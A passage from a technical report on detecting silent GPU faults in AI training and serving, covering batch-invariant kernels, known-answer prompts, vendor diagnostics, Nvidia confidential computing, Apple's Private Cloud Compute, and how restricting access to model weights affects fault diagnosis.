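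Users partly made up for the missing access by choosing to share what had gone wrong. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed community reports with helping the company identify and isolate the bugs. The company has since promised more sensitive evaluations that run continuously on production systems, and tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy.

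In a later round of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic could immediately rule out the serving layer, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Three changes to the products built on that layer had caused the problems.

### What a hardware error does to an answer

Researchers study hardware faults in serving mostly by injecting errors into a running model. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) flips bits in individual GPU instructions and sorts the results into silent data corruption (SDC), detected unrecoverable errors, and masked errors, which leave the answer unchanged.

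The last step, when the model gives every possible token a score, can mask many errors. Suppose "Paris" scores 9.1 and "Lyon" scores 4.0, and the program always picks the token with the highest score. An error that adds 3 to Lyon's score doesn't change which token is picked. If the scores were 9.1 and 9.0, adding just 0.2 to Lyon's score would change the token, and every later token would then build on the wrong one.

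The measured share of masked errors depends heavily on how a study defines corruption. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* counts any changed token as SDC. An answer that changes from "The capital is Paris" to "Paris is the capital" would count as corrupted, although no user would be worse off. A study that graded only whether the answer was right would count the same error as masked. The rate of changed tokens is therefore best read as an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers for the injected faults.

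*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) reports that bit flips can trigger hallucinations, which are fluent, confident statements with no basis in fact. The study identifies four main patterns and tracks how the mix changes as the faults become more severe. Hallucinations are probably the most awkward outcome for an operator because models also hallucinate on healthy hardware, so a single false answer gives little reason to suspect a GPU.

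The harm also depends on where and when the error occurs. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injects faults into different submodules and at different stages of generating an answer. A server first processes the whole prompt and stores keys and values for each token. It then generates the answer one token at a time, using the stored keys and values at every step. A wrong key or value from the first stage can therefore affect the entire answer, while an error near the end can affect only the last few words.

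Within a layer, results that feed into a normalisation step are a likely weak point. Normalisation rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, commonly by dividing each by the root of their mean square. For the list 1, 1, 1, 1, the divisor is 1, so the list stays the same. If a fault turns one entry into 1,000, the divisor becomes about 500. The bad entry shrinks to 2, which looks harmless, but the three correct entries shrink to 0.002 and are practically lost.

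*ReaLM* (2025) applies the kind of checksum that AEGIS uses to serving. The method suits serving because the weights are fixed, so a program can sum their rows once and reuse the sums for every request. *ReaLM* covers only transient errors in arithmetic, assuming that permanent faults are fairly easy to detect and that ECC handles memory errors. ByteDance's experience with vendor diagnostics and with a flipped bit in HBM casts doubt on both assumptions.

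These studies can show how much damage an error does but not how often errors happen, because the researchers choose how many to inject. No operator appears to have published an SDC rate for a serving fleet. If ByteDance's training rate of 0.51 incidents per million GPU-hours also held for serving, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have about 1.2 incidents a day. This is an order-of-magnitude guess, since serving loads the chips differently. A single faulty GPU that goes undetected could also keep corrupting answers for months.

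### Why the same prompt gives different bits

An operator can look for a bad replica by giving two replicas the same prompt and comparing the answers. However, on ordinary serving software, healthy replicas sometimes disagree even when the operator removes the deliberate randomness by always taking the most likely token or by giving both replicas the same random seed.

The cause is batching. A server processes many users' requests together so it reads the weights from memory only once for all of them. Batch size affects how the GPU divides up the work. With many requests, each parallel unit can compute a whole sum on its own. With few requests, some units would be idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces and adds the partial results at the end.

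As in training, adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so a user's result can depend on how many other people are using the service.

Such differences are tiny, but a single one can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a large Qwen3 model the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers.

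They fixed this with batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and a batch-invariant one splits and orders its sums in the same way for any number of requests. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. They are slower, however, because they can't use the fastest split for each batch. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of these kernels.

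With batch-invariant kernels, a mismatch between the outputs of two replicas becomes evidence of a fault, as it already is in ByteDance's deterministic training. The replicas must have the same type of chip and the same software, and must divide the model among their GPUs in the same way. A company that serves a model on three kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, can compare outputs bit for bit only between replicas on the same kind of chip. It has to compare the quality of the answers across different kinds, which is a much less sensitive test.

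### Known-answer prompts and duplicated requests

A known-answer prompt is a fixed question for which the operator has stored the output of a verified machine. The operator periodically sends it to every replica and checks whether the output matches the stored one. The prompt contains no user data, so engineers can study a failure freely. It also goes through the ordinary interface, so it works without administrator access to the server.

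Comparing only the text misses errors that don't change the answer. In the example above, an error of 3 left "Paris" in place but would have changed a fingerprint of all the scores. If each replica returns this fingerprint with its answer, comparing the fingerprints reveals such errors and exposes a bad GPU sooner. This works only if the kernels are batch-invariant, because otherwise the fingerprints of healthy replicas would differ all the time.

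By the 3/*p* rule, catching a fault that spoils one answer in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts, or about two days at one prompt a minute, which is tolerable. The choice of prompts matters more than the number, because some faults appear only with certain input values, and repeating a single prompt could miss a fault that a varied set would find. Operators should also send the prompts during normal traffic, since the faulty nodes that Ma and colleagues studied seemed to make fewer errors under a lighter load.

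A service can avoid having to choose test inputs by sending a small random share of real requests to two replicas and comparing the results. Suppose each replica answers 100,000 requests a day and the service duplicates 0.1 percent of them. This adds 0.1 percent to the computing load, and each replica takes part in about 200 comparisons a day, half with its own requests and half with other replicas'. A replica that corrupts 1 percent of its answers would cause about two mismatches a day, each with a different partner. After a few days, it would be the only replica that appeared repeatedly in the mismatches, so the operator could identify it without a third machine.

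Software can compare the fingerprints and report only the names of the two replicas, so no engineer has to read a conversation. The restriction on reading conversations matters later, if engineers want to replay the failed request, because it contains a user's private text. They could let the software replay it on the suspect replica without displaying it, or take the replica out of service and test it with synthetic prompts, though these may never trigger the fault.

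Neither duplicated requests nor known-answer prompts are a complete defence against faults like Anthropic's. A bug on every replica can produce the same wrong answer twice. Duplicated requests might have exposed the routing fault if one copy had gone to a correctly configured server. They might also have caught the compiler bug occasionally, because it depended partly on the batch size. Known-answer prompts would have had a better chance of catching these faults, provided the stored answers came from before the faults were introduced.

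### Health checks that operators have published

Published health checks mostly test for broken or slow hardware. InfoQ's *Netflix Treats GPU Reliability as a Distributed Systems Problem* (2026) reports that Netflix is building a platform for training and serving, with layered health checks and automated repair.

Databricks, a data and AI software company, has given more detail. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How we keep GPUs reliable across Databricks AI*, describe checks designed mainly for training, though the company uses the same engineering for serving. A program called gpu-monitor runs on every GPU server:

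| When | What gpu-monitor checks |
|---|---|
| When a server joins the fleet, and between customers' jobs | Computing speed, a burn-in test, the links between every pair of GPUs, whether the GPUs combine numbers correctly, memory health including spare rows, and Nvidia's diagnostics at level 2 |
| Continuously during work | Lost NVLink lanes, reduced clock speeds, network ports that go down, critical Xid messages, and the temperature difference between the GPU and its HBM |
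| Periodically on idle servers | Speed of communication between servers, with messages from 8 bytes to 2 gibibytes |

If a server fails the first group of checks, Databricks removes it from the fleet before any job runs on it. If a server fails a check while it is in use, Databricks drains it, resets it and tests it thoroughly before deciding whether to keep it.

Message size matters because the communication software handles small and large messages differently, and a fault may affect only one of the methods. Alarm thresholds matter too. In one case, a network port went down once, seven hours into a training run, and then recovered. The connection timed out after about seven seconds and the job crashed, but the monitor raised no alarm because it counted how often ports went down. Databricks now monitors the total time a port is down.

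To show why it needs these checks, the company assumes that 1 percent of GPUs have a failure each year, which gives a 256-GPU job a 19 percent chance of at least one failure in 30 days. Chen and colleagues rightly call this rate conservative. It equals 1.1 failures per million GPU-hours, while GPU problems interrupted Meta's Llama 3 run 12.6 times per million GPU-hours. At Meta's rate, the same job would have about a 90 percent chance of a failure.

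The continuous checks don't compare computed results with correct ones, so they would miss most SDC. The burn-in test and the vendor's diagnostics might catch some, although tests of both kinds missed most of ByteDance's defective GPUs. A replica that answers requests for months may also go without a full test in that time, whereas a server gets one each time it passes from one training customer to the next.

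Modal, which rents out computing capacity from several large clouds, deals with this by running deep tests at least once a week. According to its *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy* (2025), Modal has launched over four million cloud instances (rented virtual servers) and found large differences between its suppliers. One supplier's H100s ran at over 90°C for months, although the chips begin to slow down in the mid-70s. Modal also used to update the system software on its servers irregularly and test it by hand, which led to many mistakes. It now tests each version automatically and introduces it gradually, so it can withdraw a bad one before it reaches the whole fleet.

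The cloud company fal watches temperatures, clock speeds and error events, and automatically drains, resets and stress-tests a suspect server. fal's *GPU Health* also lets customers add their own health checks, some of which can run alongside normal requests. A customer could use such a check to send its model prompts with known answers, and fal would only need to know whether the replica passed.

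## Nvidia and Apple: machines that limit their own operators

Customers who run a model on rented GPUs must normally trust the company that operates the GPUs, because anyone with administrator rights on the host can read its memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to hide data from whoever runs the machine, even while a program is using the data. Nvidia's version can hide a model's weights from a data centre's staff. Apple's Private Cloud Compute also shuts out Apple's own engineers. Both designs remove tools that people use to diagnose faults.

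### Nvidia's protected virtual machine

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes Nvidia's confidential mode on the H100's generation, Hopper, and its successor, Blackwell. The mode builds on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one, the host. The host's software can normally read the virtual machine's memory. Some Intel and AMD processors can encrypt that memory and keep the host out, and Nvidia extends this protection to the GPU. Firewalls in the chip stop the host from reading the part of HBM that holds the program's data. The data there stays unencrypted, so the arithmetic units can use it at full speed.

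Starting a protected model takes several steps:

1. An administrator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it.
2. The host starts the virtual machine and hands the GPU over to it. Nvidia's driver runs inside the virtual machine, not on the host.
3. The driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a secret key and use it to encrypt what passes between them.
4. The GPU sends measurements, which are fingerprints of its firmware and settings, and signs them with a key built into the chip. The CPU supplies similar evidence about the virtual machine. This is attestation.
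5. A key service compares the evidence with a list of approved values. If everything matches, it releases the key that decrypts the weights.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPU.

If someone has altered the firmware, its fingerprint changes, and the host cannot forge the GPU's signature on the expected one. The key service then withholds the key, so the weights stay encrypted. But attestation establishes only which firmware and settings a GPU has, so a GPU with a broken multiplier would pass.

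The GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so the sender encrypts the data and puts it in a bounce buffer, an unprotected area of the host's memory. The receiver then copies the data from the buffer and decrypts it. Anyone on the host can read the buffer, but the data in it is encrypted.

Each message also carries a tag computed from its contents and the secret key. If the message changes on the way, the tag no longer matches and the transfer fails with an error. The check is meant to stop attackers, but it should also catch a bit flipped by a faulty connection or the memory that holds the buffer. The error would not show whether the cause was a fault or an attack.

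### What confidential mode switches off

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the limits on performance counters, JTAG and the management controller. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 add limits on GPUDirect RDMA and some on profiling. NVIDIA's operations guide from autumn 2025 covers profiling more broadly and warns about timing.

| Tool | Normal use | In confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Measuring what a program does on the GPU | Off |
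| JTAG | Examining a chip's internals through a dedicated test connection | Off |
| Management controller | Servicing a machine remotely through a small separate computer on its motherboard | Only basic health readings from the GPU |
| Nsight | Finding out which parts of a program are slow | Blocked |
| GPU event timers | Timing individual pieces of work on the GPU | Inaccurate |
| GPUDirect RDMA | Letting a network card read and write GPU memory directly | Unavailable |

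Nvidia turns the counters off because activity patterns could reveal something about the work. Without them, it is harder for engineers to explain why a GPU is slow, though ByteDance found that the counters looked normal on GPUs with silent errors.

The management controller normally gives technicians a remote desktop on the host, control of the power supply, and access to the GPU's firmware and counters. Nvidia blocks every path from the controller to a customer's data and reduces the rest to "an anonymous card health-only level of detail". The GPU also hides most of its internal registers from the host, presumably including many that Google Cloud considers essential for diagnosing some Blackwell faults.

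Losing GPUDirect RDMA mainly slows transfers between servers. Without it, data sent to another server has to pass through the host's memory and be encrypted and decrypted along the way. A model that fits on one server hardly needs the feature, but a training job that combines gradients across thousands of GPUs at every step depends on fast transfers.

Restarting the driver is a routine remedy on an ordinary server, but here it erases the GPU's memory. The keys the driver shares with the GPU disappear when the driver exits, and the GPU must be reset before it accepts new ones. The reset destroys any evidence of a fault in that memory, and the operator has to load the weights again.

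Developers can get the counters back in a mode called CC-DevTools. Data still passes through encryption and bounce buffers, so the program runs much as it would in production. However, a GPU in this mode reports the mode and fails attestation, so a properly configured key service would not release the real weights to it. The H100 slide deck *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood* lists the protections as off in this mode and states that nobody can change the mode while the GPU is running. An engineer who notices a problem in production therefore has to stop the work, reset the GPU and try to reproduce the problem with other weights.

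### What has changed since August 2025

In August 2025, a protected virtual machine could use only one Blackwell GPU. On Hopper it could use eight, but the NVLink traffic between them was unencrypted. A developer who wanted to serve a large model therefore had to choose between one Blackwell GPU and several older Hopper GPUs.

Nvidia has since removed this limit. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for a 2026 package that runs confidential workloads in containers list support for several B200 GPUs in one virtual machine. Nvidia says the next version adds the B300. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reports eight B200s working together with full NVLink encryption. Nvidia now offers a third generation, Rubin, in which a single protected domain covers 72 GPUs.

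The limits on diagnosis have changed much less. The functions for timing GPU events went from unsupported in August 2025 to working but inaccurate a few months later. Profiling tools and GPUDirect RDMA were still unavailable then, and neither set of 2026 notes lists them or the counters as restored. Those notes mostly cover hardware and software compatibility, so the omission is not conclusive, but operators should probably assume the old restrictions still apply.

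Nvidia currently says that systems in protected mode reach "up to 98%" of the performance of unprotected ones, depending on the workload and configuration. Even in that best case, a fleet of 10,000 GPUs would lose as much computing as 200 GPUs provide. In August 2025, one version of Nvidia's communication library slowed eight-GPU Hopper systems in protected mode by up to 10 percent, until the next version fixed the problem.

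Most of the slowdown comes from moving data, since the arithmetic runs at normal speed. On early H100 systems, encryption on the CPU limited transfers between the CPU and the GPU to about 4 gigabytes per second. Filling 80 gigabytes of HBM at that rate takes 20 seconds, compared with little more than one second at the connection's full speed. The weights then stay in HBM, so the delay would barely affect a server that answers requests for weeks, but it would matter more for one that often has to reload its weights after a fault. Blackwell GPUs can avoid the bounce buffer by encrypting data directly on the connection, but only with a compatible CPU and the right firmware and driver.

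Confidential mode also brings new ways to fail. On the eight-GPU Hopper systems, encryption uses up a supply of one-time numbers, and the program crashes if they run out. Nvidia's remedy is to restart the virtual machine. An expired certificate, an outage of the key service or a memory repair that changes the GPU's measurements can stop a healthy server from starting.

### Who still sees the error messages

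NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* sets out which readings come from the host and which from the virtual machine. The aim is to give operators enough information to keep the service running but not enough to reconstruct prompts, answers or weights. The guide does not mention ECC counts, Xid messages or vendor tests, the main evidence in most GPU diagnoses, so several entries in the table below are inferences from how the system works.

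| Evidence | Host's staff | People who control the virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| General GPU health, mode and firmware state | Yes | Probably |
| GPU utilisation, response times, program errors | If the virtual machine sends them | Yes |
| Xid messages | Probably only if the virtual machine sends them | Probably |
| ECC counts and replaced memory rows | Unclear | Probably |
| Vendor tests | Probably, after turning confidential mode off | Probably some of them |
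| Contents of GPU memory | No | Yes, if their software includes a tool to read it |

The driver writes Xid messages to the log of the system it runs on, which in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* is the virtual machine. The host's staff may notice that a GPU has disappeared, but a message about a contained memory error, for example, should appear only in the virtual machine's log.

ECC counts usually come from nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line tool. Google Cloud has customers run it inside the virtual machine to confirm that the GPU is in confidential mode, so the tool works there and presumably still shows error counts. The host's staff might also get some counts through the management controller, since a growing number of memory errors clearly bears on the GPU's health. But Nvidia's description of "health-only" access does not list the readings it includes, and outsiders can't easily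 check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study of the system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

Nvidia's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* installs DCGM, the company's program for monitoring and testing GPUs, on the ordinary servers in a cluster. DCGM needs the GPU driver, so it can't examine a GPU from a host without one. Whoever controls the virtual machine could include DCGM in its software, and a stress test such as GPU-Burn should also run there because it is an ordinary GPU program. It is unclear from Nvidia's documents whether the deeper vendor tests work in confidential mode.

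The host's staff can also shut down the virtual machine, reset the GPU and turn confidential mode off. The reset erases the weights, so they can then run any test they like. But Nvidia requires either all or none of the GPUs in a server to be in confidential mode, at least in the 2026 container package, so testing one suspect GPU this way would probably take the whole server out of service. The fault may also fail to reappear, as with the ByteDance GPU that passed every offline test after a reboot.

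In an emergency, the operator may restart or replace the virtual machine but does not get the keys or a way to log in. Under NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, installers verify this by trying to connect remotely, attach a debugger, open a console and copy the virtual machine's memory from the host. Each attempt must either fail or go through an emergency procedure that exposes neither the model nor its keys. The appendix also lists the error messages an operator should see. Nearly all concern start-up problems, such as mismatched firmware or a missing key, and none would reveal a GPU that returns wrong numbers.

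Adding a new diagnostic tool also takes time. Attestation measures the virtual machine's software, so installing another program changes the fingerprint. The key service then withholds the weights until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new version. An engineer who needs an unusual test at night may have to wait for that approval.

### A lab on both sides of the boundary

NVIDIA's *Introduction* presents this design as a way for AI developers to put their models on customers' machines while keeping the weights secret. The customer's staff control the hardware and the host, and the developer's software runs in the virtual machine, so the boundary between host and virtual machine also separates the two companies' interests.

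An AI lab that runs its own data centre operates both the host and the virtual machine. The hardware still locks out the technicians on the host, whoever employs them. It can't lock out everyone inside the virtual machine, because the program that runs the model has to read the weights. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic explains that computing on encrypted weights is not yet practical at the scale of AI models. The weights must therefore be decrypted inside the virtual machine, where the GPU treats a debugger like any other trusted program. Anyone who can log in there as an administrator, or add a program to the virtual machine's software, can read the weights too.

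A lab that wants to restrict its own engineers has to do so in the software, and NVIDIA leaves this to the model's developer. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* disables remote login, provides no root shell (a command line with full administrator rights), and keeps prompts and answers out of the logs.

The protection still depends on who approves the software. If one engineer can both build a new version and add its fingerprint to the approved list, that engineer could include a shell, wait for the key service to release the weights, and copy them. Attestation would not catch this, because the new version's fingerprint would be on the list. The lab would need a second group to approve each version, so the protection would depend on people and procedures as much as on the chip.

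A lab may also have good reasons to give its engineers access. Few people write GPU programs and trace wrong results, and the lab can vet them, whereas a large fleet needs many technicians and may be in someone else's building. NVIDIA now markets a version called Confidential Bare-Metal to AI labs that want full control of dedicated machines while keeping the infrastructure provider out. The lab's own staff could then still do most software-based diagnosis, but they would remain separate from the technicians who can replace a faulty part.

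### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for the AI models on its phones and computers. PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's own data centres, so Apple was both the hardware's designer and its operator. Unlike Nvidia's mode, PCC has to protect users' requests from the engineers who write the software.

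Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists "no privileged runtime access" as one of PCC's five core requirements, meaning that no member of staff has a special way into a running node. PCC nodes have no remote shell or interactive debugging tools, even during outages. They also have no general-purpose logging. Only logs and metrics that Apple has defined in advance and audited can leave a node.

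Engineers can therefore work only with readings that someone chose to include in advance. If a node reports the results of known-answer prompts, for example, they can use those results to find a faulty chip. Otherwise, they have to add the metric in a new release and wait for the fault to recur.

Apple also requires stateless computation, which removes evidence that other services might keep. A node deletes a user's data once it has sent the answer, and each reboot discards the keys to whatever remains in storage. Apple's engineers therefore can't go back to the node and replay a request that went wrong. During its 2025 faults, Anthropic could at least use the conversations that users chose to submit.

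Apple enforces these limits on itself by publishing every production version of its software in a log that outsiders can inspect and nobody can alter undetected. A user's device sends requests only to a node that proves, through attestation, that it runs a version in the log. If an Apple engineer built a version with a hidden shell, Apple would have to publish that version before any node running it could receive requests. A lab lacks this outside check when the same people write and approve its software.

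Physical repairs are also awkward. Apple photographs a server's components in detail before sealing it and switching on a tamper sensor. It checks the server again when it arrives at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. Opening a sealed server to replace a part presumably means repeating at least some of these checks, so replacing the whole server with a spare is probably the quicker way to restore service.

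In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud, the first time it had run outside Apple's data centres, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026). The new nodes use Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, Intel CPUs that protect the virtual machine, and a Google security chip called Titan. Apple's core requirements stayed the same. According to NVIDIA, the nodes run models that Apple and Google built together.

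Nvidia's restrictions therefore add to Apple's. Google's staff maintain servers whose contents they can't read, and Apple's staff write software for nodes they can't log in to. To diagnose a faulty GPU, Google and Apple might have to combine health readings from the host with the few metrics that Apple's software sends out. Nvidia, which made the chip, may be best placed to interpret them.

### Google's version, and what it would take to protect weights

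Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own TPUs and is meant to keep requests hidden even from Google. It uses attestation to show a user's device which software is running. As in PCC, staff have no shell access to the machines that do the computing, and Google collects usage statistics only in aggregate.

Google has an advantage in diagnosis because it designs its own chips. A live check like the one in its Ironwood TPUs could run in a sealed system without anyone seeing the computed values, as long as the chip is allowed to report that two results differed.

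Apple and Google built these systems to protect the data users send, not the models. The same limits would also make it much harder to copy weights from a serving node, because nobody can log in, attach a debugger or export arbitrary data. But the developer also has copies of the weights in storage and on the machines that trained them, where engineers may need to read the values to find a faulty server, as Meta's engineers did.

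## Which diagnostic steps need access to the weights

Apple and Google shut out their own staff to protect users' data. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND makes a similar case for protecting model weights. Training cost an estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it cheaply and without the developer's restrictions. RAND therefore recommends reducing the number of people and programs that can access the machines holding the weights.

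Each of its five security levels is meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the level below. Level 3 is the lowest that should stop a dishonest employee. At that level, no more than 20 people can copy the weights, 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 can run their own code on them through a system that limits how much data comes out. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. No outside service has access, and nobody keeps access permanently.

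RAND gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example of an output limit. At that rate, copying the contents of one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory would take about 23 years, but an operator could still export 50,000 eight-byte checksums every hour. A limit like this would block diagnostic tools that export full memory dumps but barely affect those that export only checksums.

RAND notes that popular debugging software breaks these rules because it gives users full access to the weights. At level 5, security takes priority over uptime, so engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to debug a critical production fault. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such measures. Some thought weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people had access, while others called that limit unnecessary or unworkable.

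A later report, RAND (2026), extends the framework to algorithms. This matters for diagnosis because a record of GPU activity may reveal how a model works even if it contains no weights.

### One suspect GPU, from alarm to return

The table lists the steps engineers might take if the loss jumps during a training run and they suspect a particular GPU. Nvidia documents its tools separately, so several entries are inferences from how the tools work.

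| Step | Privilege needed | Must the GPU be idle? | Are weights present? | What leaves the machine | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health readings | Monitoring account | No | Yes | Temperatures, clock speeds, error counts, utilisation | Leave out detailed utilisation |
| Driver logs | Permission to read the system log | No | Yes | Xid messages, sometimes program names | Export only the Xid lines |
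| Removal from service | Control of the scheduler | It becomes idle | Yes, until someone clears them | Nothing | Automatic removal |
| Memory clearing | Administrator | Yes | Not afterwards | Nothing | Automatic clearing before anyone logs in |
| Vendor diagnostics | Service account or administrator | Yes | Not needed | Results, sometimes an encrypted log | Clear the memory first |
| Stress test | Ordinary user | Yes | Not needed | Speed and number of errors | Clear the memory first |
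| Replay of real work | Control of the training job | Yes, apart from the replay | Needed | Whether the results match | Automatic replay within the job |
| Tensor comparison | Control of the job or access to its memory | Yes, apart from the replay | Needed | Checksums or whole blocks of numbers | Checksums only |
| Profiling | Access to performance counters | No | Yes, but rarely needed | Timings and names of operations | Profile a copy with random weights |
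| Crash dump | Same rights as the program, or administrator | The program has stopped | Usually | The program's state, possibly with memory | Leave out the memory contents |
| Bug report | Administrator | No | Yes, unless cleared | Logs, settings, register values | Review it before sending |
| Return to the vendor | Physical access | Yes | Not in the GPU once it loses power | The GPU | Keep the server's disks |

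Only replay and tensor comparison (checking blocks of intermediate results against those from a healthy GPU) need the real weights. During most of the other steps, the weights are on the machine but aren't needed, and engineers can often clear them first.

Health readings are the easiest to share. Nvidia's monitoring and testing program, DCGM, collects more than 200 of them, according to the unofficial guide *NVIDIA DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager)*. Temperatures and ECC error counts contain no information about the weights. But DCGM can also report how busy the tensor cores are and how much 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic a job uses. Nvidia turned off performance counters in confidential mode because of this kind of activity data. An operator worried about exposing its algorithms could send the hardware team only temperatures, clock speeds and errors.

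### What to save before clearing the memory

Clearing the memory protects the weights, but it can destroy evidence or make the fault disappear for a while. The ByteDance GPU that passed every test after a reboot corrupted data again a month later. Before a reset, engineers should export the error counts, the Xid messages and any mismatched checksums. They should also save the suspicious calculation with its inputs so they can repeat it later. Since those inputs may include part of the model, the saved copy belongs in encrypted storage inside the protected cluster.

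A memory test is a poor substitute for deliberately clearing the weights. It writes its own patterns to the GPU's memory, but a sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Diagnostics*, the current DCGM guide, limits the test to half of that memory. The host's memory and disks may also hold copies of the weights, and a GPU test does not touch those.

In confidential mode, the reset itself erases the weights, so a technician who takes over the GPU should not find them there.

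### Nvidia's tests

DCGM has four levels of tests. The times and contents below come from an older NVIDIA guide, *DCGM Diagnostics*, and the exact tests vary by version and GPU.

| Level | Time | Tests added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seconds | Software, permissions and settings, including whether memory rows are waiting for replacement |
| 2 | Under 2 minutes | PCI Express and NVLink, GPU memory, memory speed |
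| 3 | Under 30 minutes | Sustained arithmetic, steady work at a target speed, high power draw |
| 4 | 1 to 2 hours | A longer memory test and rapid changes in power demand |

Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support page for the company's servers, lists a run time of about 90 minutes for level 4. Nvidia recommends level 1 before a server accepts work, level 2 after a job has failed, and the longer levels when an administrator is trying to isolate a fault. The GPU should be idle during all of these tests, since they compete with running programs and the longer ones can reset the GPU's state.

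DCGM's level 2 diagnostic doesn't test sustained arithmetic, so it would be unlikely to catch a broken multiplier. Databricks pairs it with a burn-in test. Level 3 runs heavy matrix calculations and checks for wrong results, so it could find silent data corruption (SDC), though it uses only artificial numbers.

NVIDIA also cautions that a GPU with clean health readings can fail an active test, and one with an old warning can pass. A failed test does not prove that the GPU is bad, because the host, the cooling, the power supply or a missing permission may have caused the failure.

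The Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD), which ByteDance used, go deeper. Engineers can run them through DCGM or directly. According to NVIDIA's *DCGM Release Notes*, version 3.3.1 made EUD independent of DCGM's service account, the limited account under which the other tests can run, so they probably need administrator rights. The same version began reporting every Xid message that appears during a test.

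The vendor's tools may detect a fault but attribute it to the wrong device. Zheng and colleagues report that the tools identified the correct GPU in only 60 percent of cases, presumably counting only detected faults. The stress test GPU-Burn found fewer faulty GPUs but always identified the right one.

None of these tests needs the model, but they add outside software to the machine, and RAND wants as little outside code as possible near the weights. DCGM can also produce an encrypted debug log, which NVIDIA advises customers to keep in case they need to escalate a failure. If only NVIDIA can decrypt the log, the operator's security team cannot check what is in it before sending it. Clearing the weights before the test largely solves both problems, and it takes little extra time because the GPU has to be idle anyway.

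### Profiles, crash dumps and bug reports

A profile records how long each operation takes and how heavily it uses the chip. It normally contains no weights, but the names, sizes and order of the operations can reveal much about a model's design. Engineers can often profile the same program with random weights, because the time a multiplication takes depends mostly on the size of the matrices. This works less well for a mixture of experts, because random weights would send tokens to different experts, and a bottleneck in the real model might not appear.

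A crash dump is a copy of a program's state when it failed. If it includes the GPU's memory, it also includes the weights stored there. A dump with only the list of active functions and the processor's registers is much smaller and is often enough to show where the program stopped. This smaller dump is less useful for diagnosing silent data corruption, because the program may crash long after the wrong calculation.

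Bug reports are harder to classify. The register values and raw firmware data that Google Cloud wants for Blackwell GPUs should not contain a usable copy of the model. But few people outside Nvidia can interpret the raw data, so the operator must rely largely on Nvidia's description. Collecting the report after clearing the memory is safer if the fault is still visible then.

A bus analyser is a hardware tool that sits between the GPU and the host and copies all the data that passes between them. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this as a common way to debug new chips. On an ordinary server, the recording could include the weights as they load, but in confidential mode it would contain only encrypted data.

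### Returning a GPU that passes the tests

A GPU shipped back to the vendor holds no weights, because HBM loses its contents without power. The difficulty is getting the vendor to accept the return. NVIDIA says that DCGM does not determine whether a GPU qualifies for return and does not replace the offline field diagnostic used before returns. NVIDIA's return rules are fairly specific about memory faults, but a GPU that gets one in a million multiplications wrong could pass every test and still be useless for training.

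The best evidence would be a short program that reproduces the fault. A program that uses the matrix from the original failure may contain part of the model, so engineers could instead look for artificial numbers that trigger the same fault. Lei and colleagues scaled the inputs of a failing multiplication up and down and found that errors occurred only within certain ranges. Random numbers from those ranges might work as well as the real ones, and the operator could send them to Nvidia without exposing the model.

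If the search fails, the operator can stop using the GPU. This wastes an expensive device, but faulty GPUs are rare enough that a security-conscious lab can afford the loss.

### Three policies for 10,000 GPUs

How much a lab loses by restricting access depends on whether it blocks only people or also blocks the checks. Consider three policies:

- **Open access.** Engineers have administrator rights on machines that hold weights and can use any tool.
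- **Checks within the job.** Nobody can log in while weights are present, but the training software checks its own calculations, replays suspicious ones and reports the results.
- **No replay of real work.** Nobody can log in, and the software may not repeat or compare real calculations. The operator has only health readings, logs and tests with artificial data.

A lab might choose the last policy to keep the software that handles weights as simple as possible. A company that rents out hardware could also end up with this policy if its customers did not run their own checks.

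Now take a fleet of 10,000 GPUs that trains models all year, for a total of 87.6 million GPU-hours. AEGIS, ByteDance's system for checking calculations during training, found 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. At the same rate, the fleet would have

13 / 35 million × 87.6 million ≈ 33 faulty GPUs a year,

or one every 11 days. Assume also that the GPUs passed the vendor's tests before entering service, and that the same tests later find 25 to 30 percent of the faulty ones, as in ByteDance's two more recent studies.

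| | Open access | Checks within the job | No replay of real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can read the weights | Everyone with administrator rights | Nobody, in normal operation | Nobody, in normal operation |
| Faulty GPUs found, out of 33 | 33 | Up to 33 | 8 to 10 |
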